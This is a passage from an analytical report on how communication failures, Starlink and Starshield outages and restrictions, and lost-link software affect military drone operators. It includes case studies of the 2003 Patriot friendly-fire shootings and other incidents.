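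He did not specify whose screens went dark. Many small attack drones send their video to the pilot by ordinary radio, and Starlink then relays it to headquarters. Pilots of those drones could probably still see their targets, while commanders could not. A drone controlled through Starlink would have lost its video and control links at the same time.

The next month, another global Starlink outage left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation of internal Navy documents. Operators could not connect to the boats, and the test they were running stopped. The interruption caused only a delay, but one distant fault had disconnected all the boats at once, whereas a jammer usually affects only the machines near it.

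The Navy had also had a less severe problem with Starlink in April 2025, during tests with unmanned boats and flying drones. Controlling several machines at once took so much data that Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection. A Navy safety report said that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and also found fault with radios made by Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In another series of tests that summer, connections dropped intermittently, and the cause was not immediately clear.

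Congestion mostly harms the downlink, because video takes up far more capacity than orders do. Suppose six boats each send 5 megabits of video per second through a connection that can carry 25. If the equipment stores the 5 megabits left over each second, 300 megabits are waiting after a minute, and the newest picture will reach the operator 12 seconds late. A boat at 40 knots travels almost 250 metres in that time. The picture may be sharp and moving, with nothing to show that it is old. Orders are small and may still get through, but the operator would be basing them on the boat's position 12 seconds earlier. If the equipment discards the excess instead, the picture stutters or blurs, which at least warns the operator.

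Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that a cheap service available everywhere was worth the risk of an outage. That risk is easier to accept in a test off California than in an attack with armed boats already under way.

### Cut off by the provider

A satellite internet company has to know which terminals it serves and roughly where they are, so it can also refuse service to some of them. The first known case over a battlefield in Ukraine was in autumn 2022. Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* carries a Reuters report in which three people familiar with the command said Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to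 aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the cut for a failed encirclement at Beryslav, although Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

Russian forces lost access to Starlink in February 2026. They had fitted terminals to attack drones, and SpaceX then introduced a list of approved terminals for Ukraine and made terminals there reboot if they exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). The list probably did more to block the drones than the speed rule, because a drone at 180 km/h covers 6 km in two minutes and could have made its final approach before the reboot. A reboot cuts the link in both directions, so the pilot loses the video feed while the drone is still in the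 air.

### The Starshield speed limit

Eight months later, a similar restriction hit Ukraine. Its forces used Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink, to fly fast drones far beyond the range of ordinary radio. Sullivan, Milligan and Pashankar explain in *US says Trump didn't order curbs on Ukraine's access to SpaceX's Starshield* that the name covers both a network that the US government owns and operates and a service that SpaceX sells and runs over its own Starlink satellites. Much of the later argument about who was in control depends on which one people meant by "Starshield".

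On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection above a certain speed. NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* reports that a Ukrainian commander told *The New York Times* that the video stopped while his drones were on their way to Russian targets. His troops lost more than $1 million worth of drones. УНІАН's *Дрони падали з неба*, a Ukrainian summary of the *Times* article, adds that the picture blurred first, many of the drones fell, and the commander stopped almost all operations for three days. Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* reports that disconnected drones across the country drifted until they crashed.

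These drones were remotely piloted, so the losses say little about weapons that select their own targets.

The speed at which Starlink terminals lost signal was unclear at first. УНІАН gives 65 km/h for the first hours. A Ukrainian corps reported signal losses from 110 km/h, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). By 15 October terminals worked at up to 160 km/h, a person in Ukraine's defence ministry said in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. About five days later, the war analyst Michael Kofman still spoke of failures below 130 km/h, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk holds a switch over the war in Ukraine*. Ukrainian officials settled on 161 km/h, or 100 miles per hour.

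With a speed limit, unlike a complete cut-off, the pilot can keep the link by slowing down. But the medium-range strike drones normally fly at about twice the limit, according to Stefan Korshak, a defence correspondent cited by TechRadar. Slowing from 320 km/h to 160 km/h increases the time a drone needs to fly 100 km over occupied territory from about 19 minutes to about 38, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to shoot it down.

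Interceptor drones don't have that choice, because Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at up to about 600 km/h and an interceptor cannot chase one at 161 km/h. Public figures don't show how many more got through as a result. Ukraine's air force put its success rate against jet-powered drones at about 60% in September and claimed about 80% in early October. In late November, President Volodymyr Zelensky put it at about 70% for the fastest drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*. If all three figures measure the same thing, which they may well not, the rate fell by ten points after the limit but stayed above its September level.

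Starshield's 160 km/h speed limit also affected crewed helicopters, which shoot down many of the slower, propeller-driven drones. Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said in UNN's *Starshield's 160 km/h speed limit hampers the fight against jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026) that it disrupted a channel that sends the helicopters information. Their pilots kept full control of the aircraft but lost some information about the wider situation. The limit hardly affected stationary terminals or short-range drones with their own radio links.

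### Where the limit applied

In October the limit applied to Ukraine in general until full speed returned on 24 October, according to TechRadar. The limit came back in the first half of November, but accounts differ on the day, and Mint places it in the first week. On 12 November a Ukrainian official said it had been in effect for three days, according to UNN's *SpaceX denied changes following reports of a new Starshield outage for Ukraine* (2026). The official said the share of missions that failed because of the limit rose over those days from 10% to 50% and then to 100%.

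In mid-November, Zelensky said that interceptors were losing contact along the front line and over Russian-occupied territory, according to the Associated Press article *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine's Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026). By 27 November, the Starshield speed restrictions applied only over occupied territory, two Ukrainian military sources said in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. They said some missions had very high drone losses and others were cancelled.

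The boundary also matters politically. The US side already barred Ukraine from using Starshield against targets inside Russia. Hourani (2026), in *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*, quotes Zelensky's complaint that extending part of the ban to occupied land treats that land as "not ours". In practice, the boundary makes Ukrainian interceptors wait until a jet-powered drone crosses the front line, and at 600 km/h the drone then covers 10 km every minute.

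### Who imposed it

Three news organisations have reported on the Starlink slowdown, all citing unnamed sources. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk ordered it after discussing it with President Donald Trump, according to The Korea Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026). El Cronista adds that some of the Journal's sources said he had acted alone. Reuters reported that the order came from inside the White House and that Defense Department leaders received a message to slow the service. Its sources, two US officials and a Western official, did not say who had made the decision. Bloomberg's source said SpaceX had limited the terminals' connections.

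These accounts are compatible, because someone in the White House could have asked for the limit, Musk could have agreed and SpaceX staff could have carried it out. The public statements are much harder to reconcile.

| Speaker | Public position |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield (The Straits Times) |
| SpaceX | Nothing has changed (UNN); to Ukraine's defence ministry, it blamed a technical issue (TechRadar) |
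| Trump | Neither he nor Musk was responsible, he thinks (The Korea Times) |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The Pentagon has withdrawn nothing; Ukraine has to meet the terms of service (The Korea Times) |
| Secretary of State Marco Rubio | There was no White House order; Musk decides under a private commercial contract (TechRadar) |
| Zelensky | "Technically SpaceX, politically - I don't know" (The Kyiv Independent) |

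The technical explanation is the weakest. Starlink satellites pass over the ground at about 7 km per second, so a drone flying at 161 km/h adds less than 1% to the speed the system already has to handle. Airliners use Starlink at several times the drone's speed. The same terminals also worked above 180 km/h in a neighbouring EU country, according to LB.ua's *Швидкість Starlink для окупованої території України залишається обмеженою* (2026). A random fault would also be unlikely to stop at the edge of occupied territory.

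"Nothing has changed" may be true in a narrow sense. According to УНІАН, Brigadier General Andrii Biletsky said that a formal limit of 160 km/h existed before October but nobody enforced it, and that Ukrainian drones had flown at up to 400 km/h with a stable connection. LB.ua describes the new ceiling as the normal one for commercial Starlink. Someone may therefore have started enforcing an old rule, which would also fit Hegseth's reference to terms of service. That would not explain why the rule applied over one part of Ukraine and not another.

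The dispute was still open at the start of December. On 1 December a NATO representative said that the alliance could not work out who was making the decisions, according to *Рубіо*, a report by Voice of America's Ukrainian service. The next day, Rubio told reporters in Brussels that Starlink was working as it should and that the Starshield contracts were not yet in force. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said at the same NATO meeting that Ukraine could use Starlink but that its speed remained limited, according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Musk was by then saying he had restricted only Starlink. If the Ukrainian terminals run on SpaceX's own satellites under a Starshield contract that nobody has finalised, Musk and Zelensky may be describing the same restriction under different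 names.

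## What operators understand when their information is missing or old

A pilot whose video freezes still has the last frame, the planned route and some idea of what the target was about to do. That may be enough for a few seconds. After that, the quality of the pilot's decisions depends on how closely memory and guesswork match what is happening on the ground.

Researchers call the understanding behind such decisions situational awareness. The usual model, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. A failure at any level delays hazard detection and weakens the response, as Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Each level depends on the one before it, so an operator who hasn't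 perceived a bus can't comprehend that a strike would hit it.

The table shows what can go wrong when a bus approaches a truck that a drone is about to attack.

| Level | Missing data | Late data | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The operator does not see the bus | The operator sees the bus where it was a minute ago | The operator sees a symbol for a military vehicle in its place |
| Comprehension | The road seems empty, so the strike seems safe | The bus seems far enough away | The bus seems to be a second target |
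| Projection | The operator expects nobody to arrive | The operator expects the bus to arrive later than it will | The operator expects an attack from it |

As with spoofing, late or false data can do more harm than a gap the operator knows about. The Ukrainian crews who flew without video in July 2025 knew they had none and could at least allow for that.

### How far a target can get

A target that has gone out of view may be anywhere it has had time to reach. If its top speed is *v* and the data are *t* old, it is somewhere inside a circle of radius *vt*, which has the area

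*A* = π*v*²*t*²

A truck at 60 km/h covers a kilometre a minute. After one minute it may be anywhere within 1 km of its last known position, an area of 3.1 km². After ten minutes it may be anywhere within 10 km, an area of 314 km², which is a hundred times as large.

How quickly information becomes too old to use depends on the target. In one minute, a person walking at 5 km/h gets no further than about 80 m, while a jet at 900 km/h can be 15 km away, somewhere in an area of about 700 km². A minute-old picture may be good enough to find a group of people on foot again, but it can't show that they are still outside the blast area of a bomb.

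The circle is an upper limit. A truck that has to stay on one straight road is somewhere on a 20 km stretch after ten minutes, and that stretch grows in proportion to the data age, not to its square. A vehicle that keeps turning at random also tends to stay closer to its starting point. But any error in the last measured position adds to the radius.

Sending a drone to look for the truck works only if the drone gets there quickly. Suppose its camera can search *S* square kilometres a minute and the search starts when the data are *t*₀ old. After *s* minutes of searching, the drone has covered an area of *Ss*, and the circle has grown to π*v*²(*t*₀ + *s*)². The search can catch up with the circle only if

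*t*₀ ≤ *S* / (4π*v*²)

A camera that covers a strip 2 km wide at 300 km/h searches 10 km² a minute. If the drone starts searching more than about 48 seconds after losing a truck that moves at 60 km/h, the circle the truck could have reached always stays larger than the area searched. Even an early start doesn't guarantee success, because the truck can drive into an area the drone has already checked. In practice the crew would search the roads first, or ask for a radar that covers the whole area at once.

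### Experiments on delay and supervision

Even a short delay makes it harder to steer by hand. In a laboratory test published in 1993, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people move a cursor onto targets with a mouse. A lag of 225 milliseconds raised the time they needed by 64% and their errors by 214%, compared with almost no lag. The delay through a high-orbit communications satellite is longer. Even at the speed of light, it takes about half a second in total to send an order and receive the picture of its effect. The finding probably applies to a sensor operator who has to keep a laser on a moving truck, although the percentages would differ. It is much less relevant to a supervisor who approves one attack every few minutes.

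Supervisors mostly watch, and have to notice the rare moment that calls for action. Wang and colleagues tested this with 18 postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University in England, who watched simulated autonomous vehicles. One scenario showed a ground vehicle surrounded by eight others, and the other showed a drone surrounded by 14 others at three heights. After about ten seconds, up to three of the neighbours closed in from 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, which left little more than three seconds. The participants had no controls and only reported the hazards.

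They did so with screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone while the screens were off, and with both. Each person completed all six combinations three times. They then rated their own situational awareness on a scale whose overall score is

understanding − (demand − supply)

where demand is the attention that the situation requires and supply is the attention that the person can give it.

Participants had significantly lower awareness with the drone than with the ground vehicle, and their workload was higher. The drone scenario demanded more attention and they understood it less well, but they did not have less attention to give. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, even when the screens were off, and the vest did not add to their workload.

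The vest results do not show that people can supervise a drone without seeing it, because the vest still received the position of each hazard when the screens were off. A failed link cuts off the data for every kind of display. The scores are also self-ratings. An earlier comparison that Wang and colleagues cite found that such ratings reflect a person's confidence more closely than what the person actually knows, and an operator looking at an old picture may also feel confident.

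The difference between drone and ground vehicle is more likely to carry over to combat, because military drone operators also have to keep track of height. But the experiment lasted less than two hours per person, with no enemy and nothing at stake.

Most of the evidence on resuming control comes from self-driving cars that alert the driver to take over. In studies that Wang and colleagues review, seat vibrations shortened drivers' reaction times, and in one comparison of seven kinds of warning, combining sight, sound and touch worked best. A driver who looks up sees the road at once, but a drone operator whose link comes back sees only what the downlink carries and has to find out what the drone did in the meantime before giving a sensible order.

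A human check can also make a decision worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI systems together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were clearest where the AI was better than the person, while working together improved results where the person was better. The review covers decision systems in general, so it doesn't show how often this happens with weapons. But a supervisor with ten-minute-old data will often have worse information than the machine has about what is in front of it, and may overrule a correct decision.

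### Old tracks and different pictures

When a new report arrives for the common operating picture, the software compares the reported position with the tracks already on the display and updates one of them or starts a new one. When reports on a track stop, the software can leave its symbol where it was, move it along the last known course or delete it after a set time.

When sensors lose an object, the software can leave its symbol in place, keep moving it or delete it, and each choice can mislead the operator. A symbol that stays on the display suggests that a sensor is still following the object. If a truck turns back at 60 km/h while the software keeps moving its symbol forward at the same speed, the two are 2 km apart after one minute, twice as far as if the symbol had stayed put. If the software deletes the symbol, the road appears empty. Unless the display marks the age of its data,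 an operator can't distinguish a one-second-old track from a ten-minute-old one, or an empty area from one that no sensor covers.

Late reports also make it harder for the software to match reports of the same vehicle. If a truck is moving at 60 km/h, a report that arrives 30 seconds late will place it 500 m from where another radar shows it now. The software may then show two trucks. If it allows for larger differences, it may merge two real trucks into one.

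This matching can fail, though military planners tend to assume that it works. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at how Patriot air-defence batteries, radar aircraft and warships shared data during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that the communication links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there".

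Two decades later, people in the same US naval force could still have different pictures of the same aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation found the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as an incoming cruise missile. A voice message soon followed, saying "Stop shooting at us." The Gettysburg is a crewed ship, so this was not a failure of AI-directed force, but somebody in the force had the right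 information and it did not reach the captain in time.

An AI system that directs force can have better information than its operator. In 2026 the US companies L3Harris and Shield AI tested a group of Green Wolf drones in flight, according to the Polish technology magazine CHIP. The first drones detected unknown radio emissions, identified their type and passed the data to a shared network called DiSCO. Such a network can combine partial readings, so one drone might detect a signal, a second measure its direction and a third confirm where it comes from. The data went to an operator and also directly to Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software. Hivemind marked out a safe area and rerouted the drones that followed, so nobody had to analyse the signals, plot a new route and send it to each drone.

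That saves time, and in this test the software decided only where to fly. But drones can then react to something their operator has not yet seen. If the downlink fails just after the first drones detect a jammer, the jammer will be on the software's map but not on the operator's. The operator may then see on radar that the drones have left their planned route, assume a fault and order them back towards the jammer. An enemy could also switch on a decoy transmitter, and an operator who never sees the signal can't correct the software if it treats the decoy as real.

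### The British Tornado

The best-documented cases of this problem are two shootings by the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot's radar tracks an object, its computers classify it, and the crew see the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a person has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

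Patriots were assigned to intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles in this war and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

The main public account of the first shooting is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. On 22 March 2003, two Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend from about 5,500 m when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

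The Tornado's crew had no sign that anything was wrong. Their aircraft carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which responds to coded radio signals from the ground. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and there is evidence that the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the system had responded at any point during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew could use the procedure for returning with a broken IFF only if they knew about the fault.

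The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, coming directly towards them. The software had classified the Tornado jet as a missile because of its flight profile and the lack of a reply from it. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the descending jet met them. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

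The battery was operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters, not that its weapons chose their own targets. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the Patriot was in a mode that required human approval, and that an operator gave it. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. Its only contact with battalion headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The crew therefore had their own radar but not the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

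All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board believed the missing links might have made the codes harder to get, and counted this as a contributory factor. However, if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the jet would not have responded to a Mode 1 signal either.

In all, the board named eight contributory factors and gave them no order of importance. Working apart from headquarters was one, and the missing links may have contributed to another, the battery's IFF procedures. The remaining six would have existed with perfect communications:

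- the broad criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
- the rules of engagement for shooting at them
- firing doctrine and crew training
- the fault in the Tornado's IFF
- aircraft routes and airspace control that took too little account of Patriot positions
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF

U.S. Central Command's investigation gave a narrower explanation. It found that the IFF failure led the Patriot to misidentify the jet and that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings fit the facts better, because a broken IFF explains why the jet didn't identify itself but not why the software took a descending aircraft for a missile.

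According to McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), as the Tornado's crew finished their checks and started down towards their base, the Patriot's software was classifying their aircraft as a missile. The thesis uses Nancy Leveson's accident model, in which accidents most often happen when a controller's idea of a process no longer matches the process itself. The Patriot crew could act immediately, but they could observe little beyond an incorrect symbol on their screen.

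### The US F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, eleven days after the first shooting, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from central Iraq to the carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot missiles hit one near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which then labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was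 heading for it. With each report, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how they could have mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

Hawley instead attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars, not to a missile or the jet. In his account, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

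The accounts disagree on whether anyone deliberately ordered a launch, and on whether the first error was a misidentified jet or a track with no aircraft behind it. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Texas television station CBS 11, relies on unnamed Army sources who also said that an officer had ordered the launchers to be brought up, which started an automated launch. This supports Hawley on the order, although both accounts may come from the same people. The sources agree with Central Command on the origin of the track, saying that the symbol was the F/A-18.

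Riggs also reports that the screen at the second battery, Echo, showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the crew's own position. It also showed that several batteries were tracking the object. Earlier false tracks had not looked like this. The crew could have pressed another tab to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. Seconds later the screen showed the missile as destroyed, and the crew celebrated.

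Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. He considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The links between the batteries and the command centre worked and spread the error; a failed link was not the cause in either account. A second report is valuable only if it could have differed from the first. Suppose each radar produces a false missile track in 1% of cases. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.01% of cases. If the same interference affects both, they may both be wrong in nearly 1% of cases, so the second report adds almost nothing. An operator who sees "tracked by several batteries" can't tell whether the radars share a source of error.

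Another battery, Alpha, was about 160 km further south and had more time. On its screen, the other F/A-18 also appeared as a missile. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot survived. The next day Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had delegated authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. This evidence is thin and comes from anonymous sources, but it suggests that a crew without a link can still make the right decision if they have learned to doubt the screen.

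The disagreements may never be settled. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and the Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

### How much of the failure had other causes

Missing information contributed to the Tornado's loss, but better links alone would not have removed every cause of either shooting. The Defense Science Board names poor communications and situational awareness as one of three main shortfalls. Another was Mode 4 of the IFF system, which performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war. The third was that the Patriot was largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

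When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, software that is nearly always right about aircraft can still raise many false alarms. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while US Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one mission in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. The true error rate is unknown. The Board estimated that Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could lead to a shooting. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 US Patriot engagements, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

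Training made the false alarms harder to catch. Hawley writes in the 2007 report that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system "without question". Major General Michael Vane, who had requested the report's study of the incidents, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars* that Vane also described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

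Some information was missing because people had not shared it, rather than because a link had failed. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. A warning by telephone or letter might have helped those crews more than a faster data link.

The Army improved the links afterwards. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio that gives battalion command centres voice and data contact with higher headquarters, and better software for identifying and matching aircraft. Crews also began to practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's conclusions. But in 2017 Hawley found that their training was not much longer than before. He argues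 that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if someone is at the controls and every link is working.

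## What weapons do after contact is lost

A weapon that is out of contact has no crew to correct it. What it does next depends on software that engineers wrote long before and settings that someone chose before launch. The operator has to work out from those settings where the weapon probably is and whether it may still attack.

### How the software decides that the link has failed

A drone may receive no orders because the link has failed or because the operator has none to give. To distinguish these cases, the operator's station sends a short signal called a heartbeat at regular intervals, perhaps once a second. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the drone. If the timer runs out, the software treats the link as lost and starts the lost-link behaviour.

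The length of the timer is a compromise between false alarms and slow reactions to a real loss of contact. Suppose a drone is sent one heartbeat per second over a weak but usable link that loses one in five at random. A timer that runs out after three missed heartbeats in a row will cause about 23 false alarms an hour, and the drone will keep breaking off its mission unnecessarily. A timer that allows ten will cause only about one false alarm in 3,400 hours, but a drone flying at 50 metres per second will cover 500 m before it reacts. Real links do worse than this because jammers and hills tend to block many heartbeats in a row.

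Many designs therefore respond in stages. By default, a manually flown fixed-wing drone running ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for small drones, starts to circle after about 1.5 seconds without a signal and heads home after about 5. During the wait, a drone's software can also try a backup frequency, a second antenna or another satellite, or make the drone climb until hills no longer block the signal.

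The timer detects only the loss of the uplink. If only the downlink fails, heartbeats still reach the drone and it continues its mission, while the operator sees a black screen. The operator sees the same black screen if both links fail, but the drone may then have turned for home. Designers can reduce this ambiguity by having the station send the drone a message when its video stops arriving, though this requires a working uplink.

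Some weapons normally operate without contact. The Stockholm startup Nordic Air Defence showed journalists a half-kilogram interceptor, the K100XR, that works autonomously by default and has an optional data link, according to Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor*. Its operator therefore can't take a missing signal as a sign of trouble.

### Six programmed responses

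Most lost-link behaviour is some version of the responses below, and designers often combine them. A drone might circle for ten minutes, return if the link stays down, and land if its battery runs low.

| Response | Where it makes sense | What the operator can infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Reusable aircraft | It should reappear at a time the crew can calculate; if it doesn't, it has probably crashed or gone astray |
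| Loiter | Aircraft with plenty of fuel and a link that may recover | It is probably near its holding point until the fuel runs out |
| Land | Small helicopter-type drones | It is on the ground near its last position, where an enemy may find it first |
| Stop | Ground vehicles and boats | A vehicle is where it stopped; a boat drifts almost 2 km an hour in a one-knot current |
| Continue to a selected target | Missiles, loitering weapons, drones with terminal guidance | The attack has probably taken place by the expected time, with an unknown result |
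| Search for a new target | Autonomous weapons | An attack is possible anywhere in the search area until the time limit or the fuel runs out |

These inferences assume that the machine still works, but an enemy may have shot it down at the moment the link failed. If a drone should be flying home, its absence becomes evidence of a loss only once it is due back. A drone 60 km away flying at 120 km/h needs half an hour to return, so its absence after ten minutes isn't evidence that it was lost. Suppose the crew thinks there is an 80% chance that it survived, and that a surviving drone would reappear within 40 minutes 95% of the time. If it hasn't appeared by then, the chance that it is still flying falls to (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2), or about 17%.

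The same reasoning doesn't work for a weapon that is searching for a new target. Its operator expects silence whether the weapon has found nothing, hit an enemy launcher or hit a bus, so silence doesn't help the operator judge which has happened.

Returning is the natural choice for an expensive aircraft, but the crew has to keep the return route up to date. A route that was safe at take-off may later lead through a storm or past a friendly air-defence battery whose operators aren't expecting the aircraft. The route can also help an enemy find the launch site.

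The programmed return can fail. On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, on a test flight from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have turned back by itself, but it flew about 37 km (23 miles) on the wrong course and entered restricted airspace near Washington, as *The New York Times* reported later that month. It came within about 64 km (40 miles) of the city. After roughly half an hour, operators regained control through another ground station and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault and grounded its Fire Scouts.

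Nobody was hurt, and the flight involved no AI or target selection. But when the operators lost contact with the aircraft, their best guess was that it was returning home, and they were wrong. A lost-link routine rarely runs in normal flight, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the link fails.

### Steering to a target that a person has chosen

A programmed return is of little use to a small attack drone that loses its link seconds before impact. Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, the cheap attack drones common in Ukraine, steer by the picture from the drone's camera. Some Ukrainian pilots lost this picture when their drones were a few hundred metres from the target, according to *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, an article in the Hungarian magazine Qubit. The drones flew on blind and then crashed, or wandered until their batteries ran out.

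Terminal guidance runs on board the drone, so an attack can continue after the video and control links fail. The pilot flies the drone close enough to recognise the target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen. The software stores what the marked part of the picture looks like, finds the same pattern in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 12 seconds to cover the last 300 m. In that time a truck at 36 km/h moves 120 m, so a drone that only holds its course will miss.

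In terminal guidance, the software has to locate a target that the pilot has marked. A person has already looked at that particular object, though only as well as the picture allowed. Target selection is much harder, because the software has to choose which of the objects present to attack. To do this it needs some description of a legitimate target, and it may encounter objects that nobody thought of when writing the description.

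In an Auterion test at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026, a single operator used three drones to destroy three separate targets, according to Prus in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, and the software handled navigation and guidance without selecting targets.

The two tasks can still overlap. If the marked truck drives behind a building and another truck comes out, software that then tracks the second truck has in effect selected a new target. Anti-ship missiles had this problem long before drones carried neural networks. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, British warships used clouds of radar-reflecting strips to divert Argentine Exocet missiles. The missiles then homed in on a merchant ship, the *Atlantic Conveyor*, and twelve people died.

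### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

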